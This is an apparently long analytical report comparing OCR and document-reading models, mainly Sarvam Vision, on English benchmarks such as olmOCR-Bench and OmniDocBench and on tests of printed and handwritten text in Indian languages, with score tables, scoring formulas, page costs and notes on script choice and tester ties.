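| Chandra OCR 2 | 85.9 | 86.7 | 91.5 | 88.2 | 92.2 |
| Sarvam Vision | 84.3 | 86.5 | 96.3 | 81.0 | 88.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.6 | 90.5 | 82.9 | 84.3 | 87.3 |
| IndicOCR | 82.2 | 83.2 | 92.9 | 77.7 | 90.0 |
| Surya OCR 2 | 81.4 | 82.5 | 92.9 | 84.3 | 84.2 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 80.4 | 79.0 | 92.9 | 73.8 | 82.2 |
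| PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 | 78.7 | 85.1 | 96.2 | 68.3 | 83.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.0 | 79.3 | 95.4 | 64.6 | 82.2 |
| Nemotron Parse 2 | 68.2 | 64.0 | 90.0 | 28.6 | 81.8 |

Chandra OCR 2, which has 5 billion parameters to Sarvam Vision's 3 billion, scored higher in seven of the eight categories, leading by the most on old mathematics (7.2 points) and tables (3.9). Sarvam Vision was ahead only on headers and footers, by 4.8 points. Chandra's overall lead of 1.6 points is barely larger than the widest margin of error for such a comparison, ±1.4, so the two systems may be about equally good.

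The Chandra result has some outside support. Datalab's own score for the full benchmark, quoted on CodeSOTA's *olmOCR-Bench* page of published scores, is also 85.9%. The category scores differ, with 90.2% on arXiv papers in Datalab's run and 86.7% in *IndicOCR*, so Bodhan AI and AI4Bharat evidently ran the model themselves instead of copying the result.

Sarvam Vision's lead over Google's model is 1.7 points in this table instead of 4.2, entirely because of the newer Gemini's higher arXiv score.

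GPT-5.6 Sol's place near the bottom may be due more to problems with the run than to the model's ability. Its Base score was 93.9%, so about 77 pages came back empty, repetitive or with the wrong kind of characters. The older GPT-5.2 had that problem on only two or three pages in Sarvam's run. If those 77 pages were all blank and spread evenly over the categories, GPT-5.6 Sol would have scored about 82% without the failures, close to Gemini 3.1 Pro.

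Gemma-4-31B, a general-purpose model from Google that anyone can download, scored 80.4%, slightly more than Gemini 3 Pro scored in Sarvam's run. But three of Gemma's eight scores are identical to IndicOCR's, which could be a coincidence, a copying error or a sign that both used the same layout software.

The table has no results for later general-purpose models. By November 2026, Kanchwala had reported comparisons between Sarvam's newest language model, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna in *India’s Sarvam AI Launches Upgraded 105B Model, Claims Google-Level Performance*.

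### Scores on the full benchmark

Most developers report scores on all 1,403 PDFs, including the pages that Sarvam removed. These scores belong in a separate list:

| System | Full benchmark | Notes |
|---|---|---|
| Infinity-Parser2-Pro | 87.6 | Released in May 2026 |
| Infinity-Parser2-Flash | 86.0 | Faster version of the same system |
| Chandra OCR 2 | 85.9 | 5 billion parameters |
| dots.mocr | 83.9 | 3 billion parameters; developers deleted headers and footers before scoring |
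| Surya OCR 2 | 83.3 | 650 million parameters |
| LightOnOCR-2-1B | 83.2 | Excludes the headers-and-footers category |
| Chandra 0.1.0 | 83.1 | |
| olmOCR 2 | 82.4 | 7 billion parameters |
| Falcon-OCR | 80.3 | Separate layout detector |
| PaddleOCR-VL | 80.0 | 0.9 billion parameters |
| Qianfan-OCR | 79.8 | |

The two highest scores come from the developer infly's own page, *Infinity-Parser2-Pro*, and *Infinity-Parser2 Technical Report* (2026) also reports the 87.6%. Infly released both models on 11 May 2026, about three months after Sarvam's launch. It trained them on nearly 5 million document samples and, like Sarvam, used reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check. The models mainly support English and Chinese, and infly warns that they do worse on multilingual documents.

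The score for Surya OCR 2 is from Datalab's *surya ocr 2*. The other scores are developers' figures that CodeSOTA has collected. CodeSOTA's listings need checking because the site has attached some scores to the wrong categories. For Qianfan-OCR, for example, its category rankings show 42% on headers and footers and 73.1% on old scans, but its note on the model gives 92.2% and 42.0%.

Infinity-Parser2-Pro's 87.6% is 3.3 points above Sarvam Vision's score on the English split, but the two scores come from different pages, which could account for some of the gap. Systems with scores on both the English subset and the full benchmark give an idea of how much. Surya OCR 2 scored 1.9 points lower on the English subset in *IndicOCR* than on the full benchmark in Datalab's test. DeepSeek's second OCR model scored 2.5 points higher on the English subset, with 78.8% in Sarvam's table and 76.3% on the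 full benchmark in infly's. The differences for Chandra, Chandra OCR 2 and both versions of PaddleOCR-VL fall between these two.

Infinity-Parser2-Pro's 3.3-point lead over Sarvam Vision is larger than any of the six differences, so it would probably beat Sarvam Vision on the English split too, though nobody appears to have published that test. The Flash version's 1.7-point lead is too small to support the same conclusion.

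### A second test of English documents

OmniDocBench tests a wider range of documents than olmOCR-Bench. Version 1.5 has 1,355 pages from papers, books, slides, exams, newspapers and magazines, according to Nanonets' *OmniDocBench*. OpenDataLab, the group that built it, scores the whole transcription instead of checking selected facts about each page. The overall score is

overall = [(1 − text edit distance) × 100 + TEDS + CDM] / 3.

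The three parts measure text, tables and formulas:

- Text edit distance is the share of characters that would have to change to turn the output into the reference text. A distance of 0.04 counts as 96 points.
- TEDS, or tree-edit-distance-based similarity, treats a table as a tree of rows and cells. It measures how many changes would turn the system's tree into the correct one.
- CDM, or character detection matching, draws both formulas and compares the characters and their positions. A formula with one wrong subscript loses a little credit, whereas in olmOCR-Bench it fails outright.

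The benchmark also measures reading order, but that result doesn't count towards the overall score.

The 93.28% that Kumar announced for Sarvam Vision in February was a score on the official English part of version 1.5, which has 628 pages according to Sarvam AI. *IndicOCR* later reported a lower figure, 90.08, on the English part of version 1.6:

| System | Overall | Text edit distance (lower is better) | Formulas (CDM) | Tables (TEDS) | Table structure only |
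|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 | 96.36 | 0.03 | 98.55 | 93.37 | 96.33 |
| Chandra OCR 2 | 93.11 | 0.04 | 96.93 | 86.07 | 90.34 |
| IndicOCR | 92.76 | 0.04 | 97.53 | 85.10 | 90.58 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.46 | 0.04 | 95.42 | 85.87 | 90.98 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.15 | 0.06 | 95.53 | 83.46 | 88.77 |
| Surya OCR 2 | 91.13 | 0.04 | 95.67 | 81.61 | 86.37 |
| Sarvam Vision | 90.08 | 0.04 | 97.62 | 76.82 | 82.01 |
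| Gemma-4-31B | 86.71 | 0.09 | 89.48 | 79.79 | 85.19 |
| Nemotron Parse 2 | 79.12 | 0.16 | 78.94 | 74.32 | 81.09 |

Bodhan AI and AI4Bharat probably measured this score themselves, because it differs from Kumar's, so it is better outside evidence about Sarvam Vision than their olmOCR-Bench table. However, they were comparing Sarvam Vision with their own product, and the card doesn't specify which version of it they used.

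The 3.2-point difference between Sarvam Vision's two scores could come from the new version of the benchmark, the settings, or how each group converted Sarvam's output for scoring. Gemini 3 Pro's scores also differ. Nanonets gave it 88.8 on version 1.5, and infly lists it at 92.85 on version 1.6. Gemini's score is higher on the newer version and Sarvam Vision's is lower, so a general change in difficulty can't explain both differences.

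Google's own figure for Gemini 3 Pro doesn't show which model is better. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, reproduced launch-day results that give the model an overall edit distance (lower is better) of 0.115 on version 1.5. The other three models listed, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, each scored about 0.15. Subtracting 0.115 from one gives 88.5%, but this isn't comparable with 93.28% because the newer overall score uses edit distance only for text.

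The same nine systems also rank very differently on the two benchmarks. PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 rises from seventh on the English subset of olmOCR-Bench to first on OmniDocBench, while Sarvam Vision falls from second to seventh. The rank correlation between the two tables is only 0.27, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

### Why Sarvam Vision fell behind on tables

Sarvam Vision scored lower than Gemini 3.1 Pro overall on OmniDocBench only because of its table score. It was about 1.3 points ahead on text and 2.1 ahead on formulas, but 6.6 behind on tables. If it had matched Gemini's table score, its overall score would have been 92.3, 1.1 points above Gemini's.

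This seems to contradict the olmOCR-Bench results, where Sarvam Vision scored 88.3% on tables and Gemini 3 Pro scored 84.9%. Part of the explanation is that the OmniDocBench comparison used a newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 87.3% on the olmOCR-Bench tables. That reduces Sarvam Vision's lead to one point, or about nine of the 929 tests.

The rest probably comes from what the benchmarks measure. An olmOCR-Bench test checks only selected cells, so a transcription of the invented rainfall table could pass even with several other rows missing. TEDS compares the whole table, so every missing row lowers the score.

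The last column of the table above scores only the arrangement of rows, columns and merged cells, ignoring what the cells contain. Sarvam Vision is 6.8 points behind Gemini 3.1 Pro on this measure, about the same as on the full table score. Including the contents lowers each model's score by a little over five points. Sarvam Vision therefore reads the cells about as well as Gemini does but is worse at reconstructing the table's structure.

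Sarvam Vision's layout parser could explain its lower table scores. If the parser misses a table or labels it as a picture, the whole table may score zero. If Sarvam Vision handled tables exactly as well as Gemini 3.1 Pro but scored zero on one in every 13, its scores would be about 77.0 for tables and 81.9 for structure, close to the 76.8 and 82.0 in *IndicOCR*. Many smaller errors could also produce these averages.

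The output format could also have lowered Sarvam Vision's table scores. Sarvam's service can produce tables in HTML or Markdown, and Markdown can't represent merged cells. If Bodhan AI and AI4Bharat scored Markdown tables against HTML references, Sarvam Vision would have lost points on structure even where it read the table correctly. Checking the lowest-scoring tables would show whether they were missing, badly arranged or in the wrong format.

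### What a page costs

Small models are also supposed to be cheaper, but the published costs need correcting. Poznanski and colleagues list the cost of 10,000 pages as $165 for olmOCR 2 and $6,112 for GPT-4.1. Their earlier paper gave similar amounts for a million pages.

The "10K" in the 2026 paper is almost certainly a mistake for a million. olmOCR 2 reportedly processes about 3,500 tokens a second on one Nvidia H100 chip. At roughly 1,000 tokens a page, 10,000 pages would take about 48 minutes, and $165 is far too much to rent one chip for that long. A million pages would take 79 hours, which works out at about $2 an hour, a normal rental price.

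On that reading, Sarvam's price of 0.5 rupees a page isn't especially low. A million pages would cost 500,000 rupees, or a little over $5,000, compared with $1,000 for an earlier version of Mistral's OCR service and about $6,100 for GPT-4.1. The $165 for olmOCR 2 covers only computing, whereas Sarvam's price also has to cover running the service and profit.

Customers with their own hardware have other cheap options, such as IndicOCR, whose weights are free to download under certain conditions. In its developers' test, IndicOCR processed up to 6.3 pages a second on one H100. At that speed, a million pages would take about 44 hours.

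### The promised successor

Sarvam may soon have a new vision model to compare. Faisal (2026) reported in *Sarvam Unveils Upgraded 105B AI Model, Claims Gemini Flash-Lite Performance* on 23 November that Kumar planned to release vision, speech and edge models (small models that run on a user's own device) over the following two weeks. It appears that no new vision model was released by 5 December.

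Kanchwala reported that Sarvam had just released the weights of its upgraded 105-billion-parameter language model, with instructions for running and training it. If Sarvam did the same for the new vision model, other groups could run it on the English split with their own settings.

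## Does the lead extend to Indian languages and handwriting?

The evidence on printed Indian languages is mixed. Sarvam Vision beat Gemini 3 Pro in all 22 official Indian languages in Sarvam's own test. In a later test by Bodhan AI and AI4Bharat, the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly ahead in most languages but failed almost completely in two. On handwriting, Gemini 3.1 Pro led by almost 17 points.

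Sarvam kept only the English pages of olmOCR-Bench, so its 84.3% doesn't measure how well Sarvam Vision reads Indian scripts. Several reports treated the score as if it did. ICAI's *India's Sarvam AI Surges Ahead of Global AI Leaders*, on a website of India's institute of chartered accountants, said that Sarvam Vision had beaten Google's and OpenAI's models on olmOCR-Bench, "particularly in recognizing complex Indian scripts and documents". Open Source For You's *India's Sarvam AI Challenges Big Tech With 84.3% OCR Accuracy* likewise presented the score as a sign of India's AI capability in its own languages.

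### How Sarvam tested Indian languages

Sarvam AI built a separate test, Sarvam Indic OCR Bench, because it knew of no Indian-language benchmark comparable to the English ones. It has 20,267 samples, an average of about 920 per language, and each is a single block of a page, such as a paragraph. The samples come from documents dating from 1800 to the present, and the scans vary in quality.

The score is word accuracy, which is based on the word error rate (WER):

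WER = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) / words in the correct text

word accuracy = 100 × (1 − WER).

Suppose the correct text is the ten-word sentence "The rain gauge at Mill Creek froze on 3 January" and a model outputs "The rain gauge at Hill Creek froze 3 January". The output has one wrong word and one missing word, so its WER is 2/10 and its word accuracy is 80.

A model that writes nothing misses all ten words and scores 0. A model can score below 0 by writing too much. If it copies the sentence perfectly but then gets stuck and repeats "January" 12 more times, the 12 extra words give it a WER of 12/10, or 120%, and a word accuracy of −20.

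A few such failures can sharply raise an average error rate. In *Can OCR-VLMs Read Devanagari?*, Singh (2026) tested ten systems, not including Sarvam Vision, on the script used for Hindi. On blurred images, DeepSeek-OCR got at most 1.5% of characters wrong on at least half the samples. But it got stuck in a loop on 2% of samples, once writing almost 72 times as much text as it should have. These loops raised its average error rate to about 74%.

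Word accuracy also counts a whole word as wrong if the model makes one small mistake, such as missing a vowel sign. In Devanagari, these signs sit above, below or beside the consonants, and some consonants merge into a single shape. Hindi sentences traditionally end with a vertical bar. If a model writes a full stop instead and the scoring program treats the mark as part of the last word, that word counts as an error. Singh recommends ignoring such differences. Sarvam doesn't explain in its launch post how its scoring handled them.

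Testing single blocks measures how well a model recognises text, but not whether it can find every block on a page or put them in order. A model could score 95 on this test and still join the top of one newspaper article to the bottom of another. The format may also have suited Sarvam Vision, which probably reads pages block by block.

### Sarvam's results

The means below are calculated from the 22 language scores that Sarvam AI published.

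| System | Mean word accuracy | Best language | Worst language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam Vision | 87.4 | Hindi, 95.9 | Kashmiri, 55.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 82.5 | Hindi, 95.1 | Kashmiri, 44.5 |
| Google Cloud Vision | 78.5 | Nepali, 91.4 | Kashmiri, 33.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 66.3 | Hindi, 93.1 | Sanskrit, 4.3 |
| Surya | 60.9 | Malayalam, 83.8 | Maithili, 1.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 46.9 | Hindi, 85.6 | Kashmiri, −18.0 |
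| GPT-5.2 | 38.6 | Hindi, 84.9 | Sanskrit, −21.2 |

Sarvam Vision led Gemini 3 Pro by an average of 4.9 points, but three languages account for more than half of that lead. It led by 31.0 points in Maithili (81.95 to 50.96), 16.3 in Santhali and 11.5 in Kashmiri. In the other 19 languages, its average lead was 2.5 points. The scores were close in Hindi (95.91 to 95.12) and closer still in Nepali.

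Google Cloud Vision, Google's dedicated OCR service, was the only system to beat Sarvam Vision in any language, scoring 82.20 to 81.95 in Odia. It also beat Gemini 3 Pro in Odia, Malayalam and Sindhi.

Sarvam published no margins of error, and chance could explain some of the smallest gaps, but it can't plausibly explain the whole pattern. If the two models were equally good and the results for each language were independent, Sarvam Vision would lead in all 22 languages about once in four million tries.

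However, a flaw in the test could produce a consistent lead. The launch post doesn't give the prompt that Gemini received for this test either. Sarvam built the model and the test, so the samples may resemble its own training documents more than Google's.

### A second test of printed text

Bodhan AI and AI4Bharat published another comparison in September 2026 with their document reader, IndicOCR. Their test of printed text uses the same word accuracy formula and covers English as well as the 22 Indian languages. In *Bodhan AI Releases Four Indic Models for OCR, Translation and Speech*, Sankrityayan (2026) describes it as an internal benchmark that also uses single blocks.

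On the *IndicOCR* model card, Sarvam Vision scores highest with 86.6, ahead of IndicOCR (86.2) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (80.4). But Gemini scores higher than Sarvam Vision in 14 of the 23 languages, lower in six, and the same in three.

Gemini's average is low because it scored 0.8 on Manipuri and 0.2 on Santhali, where Sarvam Vision scored 81.9 and 71.9. Without those two languages, Gemini averages 88.0 and Sarvam Vision averages 87.5.

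The table compares Sarvam Vision's lead in the two tests. A minus sign means that Gemini was ahead.

| Language | Lead over Gemini 3 Pro (Sarvam's test) | Lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro (Bodhan AI and AI4Bharat's test) |
|---|---|---|
| Maithili | +31.0 | 0.0 |
| Santhali | +16.3 | +71.7 |
| Kashmiri | +11.5 | +5.2 |
| Odia | +6.6 | −7.3 |
| Sanskrit | +5.0 | −1.7 |
| Malayalam | +4.5 | 0.0 |
| Sindhi | +3.9 | +2.9 |
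| Assamese | +3.4 | −1.2 |
| Punjabi | +3.0 | −1.3 |
| Dogri | +2.9 | +2.1 |
| Marathi | +2.7 | −0.6 |
| Kannada | +2.5 | −1.0 |
| Telugu | +2.4 | −1.2 |
| Gujarati | +2.3 | −1.2 |
| Bodo | +2.0 | 0.0 |
| Bengali | +1.8 | −0.9 |
| Urdu | +1.3 | −0.9 |
| Konkani | +1.1 | +0.1 |
| Hindi | +0.8 | −0.6 |
| Manipuri | +0.8 | +81.1 |
| Tamil | +0.7 | −0.2 |
| Nepali | +0.3 | −1.2 |
| English | not tested | −1.1 |

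Most of Gemini's leads are tiny. The main exception is Odia, where it is more than seven points ahead. Its 14 wins to six are not strong evidence that it is better, because two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in nine.

Sarvam's February lead in the most widely spoken Indian languages had disappeared by September. In the 20 Indian languages other than Manipuri and Santhali, Sarvam Vision averaged 87.6 in Sarvam's test and 87.1 in the later one, while Gemini's average rose from 83.1 to 87.5. As with Gemini's English arXiv score, the rise could come from the newer model, a better prompt or different pages.

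### Ties between the testers and Sarvam

Free Press Journal's *Bodhan AI, IIT Madras & NVIDIA Launch Open AI Models* (2026) describes Bodhan AI as an AI centre incubated at the Indian Institute of Technology in Madras. Sarvam co-founder Kumar also co-founded Bodhan AI's partner, AI4Bharat, and Business Today (2025) reports that Sarvam's other founder, Raghavan, was AI4Bharat's chief mentor. IndicOCR also uses a tokenizer from one of Sarvam's language models.

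These ties might make the testers sympathetic to Sarvam, but the testers also compete with it. Bodhan AI charges 0.2 rupees per image for IndicOCR, less than half Sarvam's price per page. The published results don't consistently favour either company. Sarvam Vision scores higher than the testers' own product on printed text but well below it on handwriting, where Gemini beats both.

### Did the choice of script cause the near-zero scores?

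Gemini 3 Pro scored 89.33 on Manipuri in Sarvam's test, but its successor scored 0.8 on a different test seven months later. The most likely explanation is that the two tests used different scripts. People write Manipuri in both the Bengali script and an older one, Meitei Mayek, which has returned to official use.

Sarvam's samples were probably in the Bengali script. The language list on Sarvam AI's *Document digitisation* page writes the name of Manipuri that way, and several models did about as well in Manipuri as in Bengali:

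| System (version in Sarvam's test / later test) | Bengali, Sarvam's test | Manipuri, Sarvam's test | Manipuri, later test | Santhali, Sarvam's test | Santhali, later test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam Vision | 92.6 | 90.1 | 81.9 | 80.3 | 71.9 |
| Gemini (3 Pro / 3.1 Pro) | 90.8 | 89.3 | 0.8 | 64.0 | 0.2 |
| Surya (earlier version / OCR 2) | 70.8 | 67.1 | 0.1 | 31.2 | 0.1 |
| Gemma (3 27B / 4 31B) | 65.1 | 65.7 | 0.1 | 36.4 | 0.2 |

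GPT-5.2 doesn't fit this pattern, since it scored 70.5 in Bengali and only 3.3 in Manipuri.

Bodhan AI and AI4Bharat probably used the Meitei Mayek script for Manipuri, because Sankrityayan reports that IndicOCR covers 13 scripts. The usual scripts for English and the 22 Indian languages total only 11 if Manipuri is written in the Bengali script and Santhali in another language's script. Meitei Mayek and Ol Chiki, a script created for Santhali in the 1920s, bring the total to 13.

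Script explains the Santhali scores less fully. Sarvam's language list shows Santhali in Ol Chiki, so both tests may have used that script. If they did, Gemini 3 Pro read it fairly well and Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly at all, which would be strange. But Sarvam's documents go back to 1800, more than a century before Ol Chiki existed, so some of its Santhali samples may be in Bengali, Devanagari or Latin letters. Models that can't read Ol Chiki would then get partial scores like those in the table.

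A near-zero score also doesn't prove that Gemini 3.1 Pro couldn't read the pages. It may have recognised the words but written them in a more common script, which would make every word count as wrong. A clearer prompt might fix that. Someone who reads Manipuri could find out whether this happened by looking at a few of Gemini's answers.

The failure matters to users in either case. In an archive's Meitei Mayek documents, Sarvam Vision would read about four in five words correctly, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, as Bodhan AI and AI4Bharat ran it, would read almost none. Sarvam's test suggests that the choice of model makes little difference for Manipuri documents in the Bengali script.

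Different scripts may also explain Sarvam Vision's 31-point lead in Maithili. Most people now write Maithili in Devanagari, but many older documents use the Tirhuta script. Surya scored 81.9 in Hindi and 80.9 in Nepali, both written in Devanagari, but only 1.9 in Maithili. That would make sense if many of Sarvam's Maithili samples were in Tirhuta. In the later test, Surya's newer version scored 67.6 in Maithili, while Sarvam Vision and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied at 86.7. If the later samples were in Devanagari, Sarvam Vision's large lead would apply only to older documents.

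### Handwriting

Bodhan AI and AI4Bharat also tested handwriting in English and 12 Indian languages. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 72.0 on the *IndicOCR* card, IndicOCR scored 66.7 and Sarvam Vision scored 55.4. Gemini beat Sarvam Vision in all 13 languages:

| Language | Gemini 3.1 Pro | IndicOCR | Sarvam Vision | Gemini's lead over Sarvam Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 84.4 | 80.7 | 77.7 | 6.7 |
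| Urdu | 54.4 | 46.4 | 44.4 | 10.0 |
| Hindi | 83.1 | 77.6 | 72.3 | 10.8 |
| Telugu | 72.0 | 53.5 | 59.1 | 12.9 |
| Punjabi | 70.1 | 69.4 | 54.8 | 15.3 |
| Kannada | 73.8 | 69.6 | 57.7 | 16.1 |
| Bengali | 74.8 | 71.3 | 58.3 | 16.5 |
| Marathi | 79.0 | 70.2 | 61.8 | 17.2 |
| Malayalam | 63.9 | 60.5 | 45.6 | 18.3 |
| Tamil | 80.5 | 76.8 | 60.5 | 20.0 |
| Gujarati | 60.0 | 55.9 | 39.2 | 20.8 |
| Assamese | 71.6 | 66.1 | 47.8 | 23.8 |
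| Odia | 66.7 | 68.2 | 40.6 | 26.1 |

On printed text in the same 13 languages, Gemini averages 91.6 and Sarvam Vision 90.3. Handwriting therefore lowers Gemini's average by about 20 points and Sarvam Vision's by 35. Sarvam may have trained its model on too little modern handwriting, since its list of training material includes historical manuscripts but not forms or student work. A larger model may also be better at working out an unclear word from the rest of the sentence.

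Sarvam's launch post shows Sarvam Vision transcribing a student's handwritten essay about the former Indian president A. P. J. Abdul Kalam. The transcription is fluent, but the essay is in English, the model's best language in the handwriting test.

Sarvam Vision's small lead on the old scans in olmOCR-Bench doesn't contradict this result, because that category mixes historical letters with typewritten documents.

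No model in the comparison is accurate enough to transcribe Indian handwriting without a person checking the result. Gemini's score corresponds to 28 errors per 100 words, and most of the other models did much worse. In handwritten Bengali, Datalab's Chandra OCR 2 scored 6.6 and Surya OCR 2 scored 10.0. *IndicPage OCR*, from a research group at the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad, also found a large gap between commercial and freely available systems on handwritten Bengali pages. The freely available IndicOCR has since closed most of that gap, scoring 71.3 to Gemini's 74.8.

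*UniLipi* (Ghosh, Gunda and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model for historical manuscripts, built at the same institute and trained on 32.5 million artificial lines of text in 13 Indian scripts. It reports that the model gets 6.9% of characters wrong. This isn't comparable with Gemini's 28%, which is the share of words it gets wrong. If each character has a 6.9% chance of being wrong, the chance of getting a whole five-character word right is 0.931⁵, or about 70%, so about 30% of such words would contain an error.

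### Other tests of Indian languages

The other main comparisons leave out Sarvam Vision, but they help show whether Sarvam's results are believable. *IndicVisionBench* (Faraz, Akash and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 876 printed and handwritten pages in ten Indian languages. The pages come from Wikisource, a free online library where volunteers had already checked the transcriptions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most accurate model in every language. OpenAI's GPT-4o did poorly, with a word-level error of 94.67% in Malayalam, compared with Gemini's 59.64%.

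Singh's results for Devanagari independently support Sarvam's finding that Gemini was far ahead of OpenAI's model in Indian languages. On 300 real scans, he scored each system from 0 to 100 by how many short runs of characters and words its output shared with the correct text. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 86.3 and GPT-5.5 scored 58.5. The lead Sarvam reported for its own model over Gemini has no independent support.

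A model as small as Sarvam Vision could also plausibly keep up with Gemini. Krutrim, another Bengaluru company, took a 3-billion-parameter document reader from Nanonets and trained it on 1.1 million pages in Indian languages. The original could barely read Kannada, with a word-level error of 99.38%. *Designing Production-Scale OCR for India* (Faraz, Kolla and colleagues, 2026) reports an error of 18.80% for the retrained version, Chitrapathak-2, close to Gemini 2.5 Flash's 17.18%. Chitrapathak-2 beat Gemini in Telugu and trailed it in the other eight languages tested. Krutrim used Google's OCR service to transcribe the training pages, so it didn't need people to do it.

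A model's score in English is a poor guide to its score in Indian languages. Chandra OCR 2 beat Sarvam Vision on the English subset of olmOCR-Bench but finished 22 points behind it in Bodhan AI and AI4Bharat's printed-text test. The Allen Institute's olmOCR scored 93.4 on clean, computer-made images of Hindi text but only 40.5 on Singh's real scans. Those scans contain only words and short phrases from Sanskrit books, which puts a model designed to read full pages at a disadvantage. But the drop is large enough to suggest that Indian-language tests should use real documents.

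The 876 pages in *IndicVisionBench* are public, and running Sarvam Vision on all of them would cost about 440 rupees, or roughly $5. This would be a useful check because neither Sarvam nor AI4Bharat chose the pages, though Sarvam may have trained on some of them.

A newer Indian model, Patram 1.5, also needs testing. BharatGen, a government-backed group led by the Indian Institute of Technology in Bombay, released it on 26 November 2026 with 7 billion parameters and free weights. Faisal (2026) reports in *BharatGen's Patram 1.5 Is a 7B AI That Reads India's Documents* that it reads scanned forms, handwritten notes and pages that mix English with Indian languages, and that it marks text it can't make out instead of guessing. That could be especially useful for handwriting, if it marks the right words. No comparison with Sarvam Vision appears to have been published.
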